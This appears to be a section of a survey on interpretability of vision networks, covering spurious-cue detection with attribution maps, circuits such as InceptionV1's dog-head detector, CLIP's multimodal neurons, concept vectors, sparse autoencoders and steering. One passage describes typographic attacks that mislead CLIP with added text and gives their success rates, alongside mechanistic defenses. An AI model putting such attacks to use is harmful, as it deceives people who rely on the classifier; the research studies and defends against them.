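In a small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every automobile in the training images had a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner, and no cat did. The network was 98.0% accurate on marked test images and 63.0% accurate on clean ones. On marked images, the highest point of the attribution map fell on the marker 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it still fell in the empty corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM.

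In the watermark experiment, by contrast, the empty area received only average scores, even when the watermark always appeared in the same place. The difference may come from the methods, since *Feature salience* tested neither the plain gradient nor Grad-CAM. The marker was also a perfect cue for automobiles, while the watermark was wrong for a fifth of the photographs.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* instead traces a prediction back to parts of particular training images. The researchers put a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog photographs used for training, varying the proportion from 0 to 100%. They then added the patch to photographs of ships and traced the predictions back to the training images. As the proportion of patched dogs rose, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. The same approach could reveal a cue that doesn't appear in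 the test image.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that when a cue is rare, many maps can look fine simply because their images don't contain it. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, ten randomly chosen photographs will all lack one with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a cue appears in only 1% of photographs, even 100 randomly chosen ones will all lack it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

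Methods that analyse a whole dataset, such as SpRAy, reduce this risk. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that such clustering finds only cues that produce high scores in similar places, and that a person still has to decide whether an unusual group of maps reflects a valid strategy or a spurious one. That decision can be hard. Among the horse images, for example, SpRAy also found a cluster of maps focused on wooden hurdles, which are evidence of horses in many settings.

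*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) replaces some of this judgement with statistics. It divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution scores, and compares the average rankings of three models over the whole dataset. A permutation test then estimates how likely differences this large would be by chance. Comparing models helps to control for salience, because a bright corner that gets high scores in every model won't produce a difference between them. But the blocks are fixed, so the method is better suited to detecting reliance on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray than on grass, which can appear anywhere in a photograph.

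In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal them to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that aren't confined to a single region, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested reliance on a cue that the network didn't use.

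### People reading the maps

An attribution map helps only if the person looking at it interprets it correctly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues found that the attribution methods they tested could reveal a planted link between labels and backgrounds. But when they asked people to judge whether a model was defective, participants relied mainly on the model's answers and failed to identify defective models from the maps.

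*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 online participants had to learn how a classifier behaves. One task used a classifier of huskies. Participants saw five examples and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. Some saw explanations with the examples, while a control group saw maps that contained no information about the classifier. The uninformative maps made people worse at predicting its output than having no explanation.

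This is a serious problem if the finding about watermarks applies widely. A map that mostly reflects bright edges would look like an explanation, and users could not tell from the map alone that it showed little about the network. The experiment also measured whether people could predict the classifier's mistakes, which is more useful than measuring whether they trusted the maps. Someone who has learned from a map that a classifier relies on snow should be able to predict its mistake on a husky in the snow.

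### Training the network to produce better maps

When a map reveals that a network relies on the background, the network can be trained until the map falls on the object. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this also changes what the network uses. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. They planted one of three cues in the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with each garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95% of cases.

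They compared two ways of using an outline of the garment during training. The first acts on the attribution map, either by penalizing scores outside the outline or by training the map to match the outline. The second changes the training images, for example by adding copies that show only the garment. They then tested the networks on images where the cue no longer predicted the garment.

For a ResNet-18, training on the maps increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Removing the surroundings from training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the maps less. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the altered test images. As with IRM, a user without such images would have to choose the strength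 without this information.

They also measured reliance directly, by testing the networks on images with only the garment or only the cue. The difference between the two accuracies shows which one the network can use better. Training without the surroundings shifted this difference towards the garment most reliably when the cue was a corner square or a strongly predictive background. It helped less with the colour cast, because the garment keeps its tint when it is cut out.

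The improvement in the maps also depended on the explanation method. The researchers had trained the networks with gradient maps, and the share of attribution on the garment rose most clearly for gradient-based methods. It rose less, and less consistently, for methods that cover parts of the image or fit a simpler model. Pillai and colleagues found the same pattern.

A fidelity test might not expose the problem, because before the additional training the network does use the coloured square, so a map that highlights it can be very faithful. In one case, where the square matched the garment 95% of the time, a combination of the methods improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and the position of the maps, but the fidelity score fell for the explanation methods tested. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had, in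 which case a user who saw only the maps would have overestimated how much the network had improved.

### From a map to a test

An attribution map that highlights the background can be wrong, but it identifies a specific cue that we can check. If it highlights grass, we can test the network on photographs that show grass with an animal rarely found on it. *UNMASK* (2026) uses this idea to screen suspected cues in text classifiers. It measures how often a classifier gives the label associated with a cue to examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, then compares this rate with the rate for examples without the cue.

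In our case, we would count how often a network labels horses as cows when they stand on grass and when they stand on sand. Suppose it makes this mistake for 30 of 100 horses on grass and 10 of 100 on sand. The difference is about 3.5 standard errors, far more than we would expect by chance. But horses on grass may also be further from the camera or partly hidden, so the comparison doesn't prove that the grass caused the errors. UNMASK therefore follows the screening with counterfactuals, which are edited versions of the text that test the cue. In a photograph, we could replace the grass with another surface, and control for the effects of editing by replacing it with different grass.

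A map that highlights the cow gives us a less definite claim to test. It suggests that the answer will survive changes to the surroundings, but each new background tests only one change, and the cue that matters may be one that nobody has tried. Even a perfectly placed map doesn't show which property of the object the network used, as with the cat in elephant skin. In Dembinsky and colleagues' colour-cast images, the tint covered the garment as well as the background, so a map could lie entirely on a shirt that the network recognized only by its tint.

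## Neurons, concepts and circuits that respond to an object in many forms

To find out which property of an object a network detects, researchers study individual units and circuits, which are groups of units connected by weights. Because the weights show which inputs each unit adds up, studying a circuit can reveal how the network turns different views of an object into the same response.

### How a network builds a dog-head detector

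Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1, the ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. ImageNet contains about a hundred kinds of dog, and the network has many units for features such as snouts and fur. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Separate groups of units detect parts of heads that face left and parts of heads that face right.
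2. These two pathways run side by side for three layers. They inhibit each other through negative weights, so evidence for a left-facing head reduces the response of the right-facing units.
3. Later units receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". In a simplified version, l and r are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two pathways compute L = max(0, l − r) and R = max(0, r − l), and the final unit computes H = L + R.

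| Image | l | r | L | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Jumble of eyes, fur and snouts | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mirroring the photograph swaps L and R, so their layer is equivariant, and H stays the same. In the earlier cow classifier, the sum stayed constant even though the evidence switched from grass to a cow's head. Here both units that feed the sum respond to a head, so the evidence still comes from the animal.

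In the last row, the inhibition prevents a response to the jumbled parts. A unit that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would also be invariant to mirroring, but it would respond to the jumble too. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more selective solution.

The weights also depend on position. Units that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. In the final step, the regions of positive weight extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, which lets the snouts converge on the same point.

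A network may need separate units for different views of an object because of where those views lie in a layer's activation space. Suppose that along some direction in a layer, left-facing dog heads lie at −2, right-facing ones at 2, and cat heads at 0. A unit that takes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero has a single cut-off, so if it responds at both −2 and 2, it must also respond at 0. Two units can separate the dogs from the cats. Of the three kinds of head, max(0, −x − 1) responds only to left-facing dogs and max(0, x − 1) only to right-facing ones, so their sum is 1 for both kinds of dog head and 0 for cats.

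In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule that one such unit can separate a concept's examples from everything else only if the convex hulls of the two groups don't touch. A group's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains it.

The evidence for the dog-head circuit is less complete than for the simpler curve detectors in the same network. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for the curve detectors, including drawing curves at controlled angles, rotating photographs until the neighbouring detector responds instead, and setting weights by hand to recreate the detectors. For the dog-head unit, *Zoom In* relies on generated images, photographs that excite the unit, and the weights themselves, and leaves testing the circuit by editing those weights for later. Olah and colleagues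 also mention more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways, so we don't know how much of the final response depends on these mirrored pathways.

### Rotated, resized and recoloured copies

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, reports that many units in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another. Mirrored pathways are one example, and curve detectors, which come in ten orientations, are another. If the orientations are evenly spaced, turning a curve by 36 degrees moves the peak of activity to the next detector. This satisfies f(gx) = g′f(x), where g turns the curve x, f gives the list of ten responses, and g′ shifts that list by one place.

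The network learned the rotated versions from its training images, since convolution repeats a filter only at different positions. It also learned colour detectors for many hues and circle detectors of many sizes, with the small ones in early layers and the large ones in later layers. Some families of detectors cover changes that have no simple mathematical form, such as the snout length of dog heads.

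Later units can combine the outputs of a family of units into an invariant response. The units in one family detect a boundary with green on one side and purple on the other, each at a different angle. They feed a unit that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple, whatever the image's orientation. In the same way, small curve detectors feed small circle detectors, and large curve detectors feed large circle detectors.

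This works because the weights share the symmetry of the units. If T rotates every unit to the next member of its family, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b. Designers of rotation-equivariant networks impose this equation. In InceptionV1 it holds approximately, as a result of training.

To test their account, Olah and colleagues trained a new network on ImageNet, forcing half its units to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. As they expected, the network developed counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. Its accuracy was very poor, which they attribute to a lack of tuning. The experiment therefore supports their account of the features but doesn't show that the design is useful.

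Some families lack a member, and others contain a unit with slightly different connections. The researchers found the families by looking through the units, and chose some examples because their weights were especially clean. They also found that rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs are common. This would fit with the failures on upside-down vehicles that Alcorn and colleagues found, since a network can detect edges and curves at every angle without having a detector for an upside-down bus.

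### Photographs, drawings and written names

A photograph of a person and their written name have almost nothing in common in pixels. In 2005, neuroscientists reported single human neurons that responded to photographs of a particular person, such as the actor Halle Berry, and to drawings of that person and their written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues found similar units in CLIP (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). One responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

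Goh and colleagues tested selectivity most closely for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. They labelled about 650 images that excited it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that produced a response more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The unit also responded, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues therefore compare such units to topics rather than to detectors of a single person.

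In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. But a concept needn't have its own unit. CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of units, and OpenAI reports finding no "San Francisco" unit, although CLIP could often recognize photographs of the city.

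CLIP's response to written names also causes errors. For example, adding the word "pizza" eight times to a photograph of a chihuahua made "pizza" the top label, with a probability of 83.7%. Goh and colleagues measured how often such typographic attacks worked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a linear classifier on CLIP's representations.

| Added text | Wrong label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
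|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers had searched for texts that would work, so these rates don't apply to arbitrary words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports a broader result from the SCAM benchmark, where misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

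Unioning over cases helps explain the errors. Suppose a spider unit adds the evidence from the picture to the evidence from any text. A photo of a spider gives 3 + 0 = 3, and a photo of a dog with the word "spider" on its collar gives 0 + 3 = 3. Later layers that receive only this sum have no information about which case produced it. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. A written name is often good evidence of what a caption will mention, which is useful when CLIP matches images to captions, but it can mislead the model when the task is to name the animal in the photograph.

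### Does a concept's position matter?

The studies so far started with a unit and looked for what it responds to. To compute a concept activation vector (CAV), we instead start with a concept that a person has chosen, such as stripes. We collect images with and without stripes, record a layer's activity for each, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The CAV is the direction v along which the classifier's score for "striped" increases fastest.

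To find out whether stripes count towards the label "zebra", we compute

S = ∇h · v,

where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activity. If S is positive, a small step in the striped direction raises the score. The method's summary figure, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Researchers compare it with the scores of vectors trained on random images.

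Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, used this method to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. They trained one vector on images with stripes only on the left and another on images with stripes only on the right. If the network is invariant to position, the two vectors should have the same effect.

For example, suppose a layer has one unit for the left half of the image and one for the right, so that the two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the network averages both halves to compute its answer, the gradient is (½, ½), and S is ½ for both vectors. If it instead weights the left half by 1 and the right half by −1, S is 1 for stripes on the left and −1 for stripes on the right.

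Nicolson and colleagues tried this on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, which let them control what the network had to learn. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often scored no differently from random vectors. The test therefore detected a dependence on position that the researchers had built into the task.

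Equal scores would be weaker evidence. If the weights in the example were 1 and 0.1, S would be positive for both vectors and the TCAV scores would be equal, even though stripes on the left would have ten times the effect. Comparing the sizes of S as well as the signs would reveal the difference.

A concept vector can also capture more than its label suggests. In another version of the dataset, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The vector for "red" then had a high score for the class "striped triangles", even though the class wasn't defined by colour. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used redness. This accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but it might still have used it. Recolouring the triangles would show whether it did.

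The results also depend on the layer. In a ResNet-50, a linear classifier could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested, but the TCAV scores showed a positive effect of stripes on "tiger" in a late layer and no clear effect in earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers before drawing conclusions about the network.

### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Examining single units avoids this limitation, but some units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another detects cars by their wheels and windows, but the next layer spreads this information over units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this sharing, which they call superposition, lets a network store more features than it has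 units.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the shared features. It turns a layer's activity x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zD.

Each row of D is a direction in the layer, and each entry of z shows how strongly that direction is present. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² together with a penalty for using many entries of z. It doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers interpret them afterwards, usually from the inputs that activate them most.

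Some SAE features respond to a concept in many forms. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes sentences such as "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. The model used the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, while language-specific features helped to produce the answer in the right one. The shared features follow the meaning of a sentence across translations, which is the kind of invariance that researchers look for in paraphrase studies.

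### One concept or several pieces?

An SAE can also divide one concept among several features. Suppose a layer represents a dog's head at angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE could use four features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At 30 degrees their activities are 0.87, 0.5, 0 and 0. At 210 degrees they are 0, 0, 0.87 and 0.5.

The SAE reconstructs the head perfectly at every angle, with at most two features active at a time. But the two views share no active feature, so none of the four features simply means "dog's head". Someone who looked at the features one by one might conclude that the network has no common representation of the head, even though all views of it lie on one circle. Turning the four directions by 45 degrees would give an equally good SAE with different features, so the features needn't correspond to any real divisions in the network.

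Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this kind of division "tiling". They studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs partly captured each concept with a compact group of features and partly divided it into regions, often with several redundant features for the same region. The researchers argue that this could explain why SAEs trained on the same network can produce different features. Their examples come from language, so they don't show how often SAEs split an object by viewpoint.

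In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues propose grouping related directions into blocks. Their method selects a block by its length, which is √(z₁² + z₂²) for a block of two. In the dog-head example, this length is 1 at every angle, so it shows that a head is present regardless of pose. The two separate numbers show which way the head faces. One block therefore contains both an invariant and an equivariant signal, which is close to the arrangement DiCarlo and Cox propose for the brain.

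Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of the individual shapes, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. A large advantage was expected because these mixtures had the structure the method assumes. The blocks also described real activity from the vision model DINOv3 more compactly than SAEs did, and most of the recovered concepts had two to four dimensions.

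Fel and colleagues report that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from a single continuous curve of activity. If so, the rotated copies in the earlier circuits may be samples from one structure rather than independent features. The same researchers also found structures in DINOv3 that represent lighting and shadows independently of the objects in a scene. This suggests that DINOv3 keeps some nuisance variables in an organized form instead of discarding them.

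### Are single neurons cleaner than they looked?

Much of the case for SAEs rests on the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. But according to Zhang and colleagues, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in 2026 that neurons that seem to mix concepts often detect a single coherent pattern. Goh and colleagues could interpret 76% of the CLIP units in the sample, which also suggests this.

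Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples, so the inputs that activate a neuron always form a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. Whether a neuron mixes concepts then depends on our vocabulary. But some neurons seem to detect separate things. Olah and colleagues generated images that excited InceptionV1's unit for cats and cars. The images showed eyes and whiskers as well as shiny car fronts, rather than a feature shared by cats and cars.

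If most neurons are clean, meaning that each detects a single pattern, researchers can study invariance without first training an SAE, and their results won't depend on its settings. But a clean neuron isn't necessarily invariant. The units that detect left-facing dog heads are clean, yet they stop responding when the dog turns round. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, cleanness is closer to specificity than to invariance, so researchers still have to test each neuron on different views of the same object.

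### Switching features off and turning them up

Researchers test whether a feature that responds to every view of a dog also affects the label by changing the feature's activity while keeping the input the same. In ablation, they set the activity to zero to see whether the label depends on the feature. They can also raise the activity or move it towards another value, which is called steering, to see whether the feature can change the label.

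Goh and colleagues tested their account of CLIP's emotion units with a simple form of steering. They gave CLIP a blank image, raised one unit's activation, and found that the score for the matching emotion word increased. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in each of the three languages. This result is stronger evidence of a shared representation than overlapping activity alone, because the same intervention changed the meaning in the same way in every language.

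Steering can also exaggerate a feature's role. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but the value was too extreme to reveal much about the feature's role in ordinary text. Changing one feature may also produce activity that no real input would cause. In the dog-head example, adding 1 in the direction (0, 1) to a head at (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and corresponds to no angle. Bhalla and colleagues instead moved Llama's activity between the average positions for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

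Ablation has helped to separate the two kinds of evidence that CLIP combines, pictures and written words. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) switches off the attention heads that carry information about written words. This improved results on ImageNet photographs with misleading words by up to 19.6% without retraining, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed high. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) made larger models answer questions about such images more accurately by intervening on circuits in their vision encoders. Since CLIP's recognition stays mostly intact when the heads that carry written words are switched off, its response to the picture must be at least partly separate from its response to the words, even if both reach the same units.

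A feature that seems perfectly represented can also fail such a test. In *The Objective Decides* (2026), Liao and Cao trained a small network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. The pendulum's energy stays constant as it swings, and a linear readout could recover it almost perfectly from the network's activity. They then replaced the activity along the energy direction û with its value from another state:

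h′ = h + û(û · h_donor − û · h).

If h is (1, 2), the donor's activity is (4, 5) and û is (1, 0), the result is (4, 2). The network's prediction hardly changed, and the small changes had a correlation of −0.01 with the donor's energy. When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same activity to predict how far the pendulum would swing, the correlation was 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses such a quantity. But because they trained the new output for this purpose, the second result shows that the information was usable but doesn't show that the original network used it.

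A failed replacement doesn't prove that a network ignores the information, because the network may hold copies of it in other directions. Liao and Cao therefore treat their estimates of use as lower bounds. The dog-head circuit could have the same problem. If we switched off the final unit, the direct connections that bypass it might still carry enough evidence to produce the right label.

Replacement could test the dog-head unit more thoroughly if we also varied the viewpoint. We could render a dog and a cat at the same series of angles and, at each angle, replace the unit's value for the cat with its value for the dog. If the network uses the unit in the same way in every pose, the score for "dog" should rise by a similar amount at each angle. If the score rises only when the animals face left, the unit's effect depends on the pose, even if its activity doesn't. Changing the layer's activity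 by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the effect could come from any disturbance of that size. Researchers have compared interventions across languages, but such tests across viewpoints are still rare.
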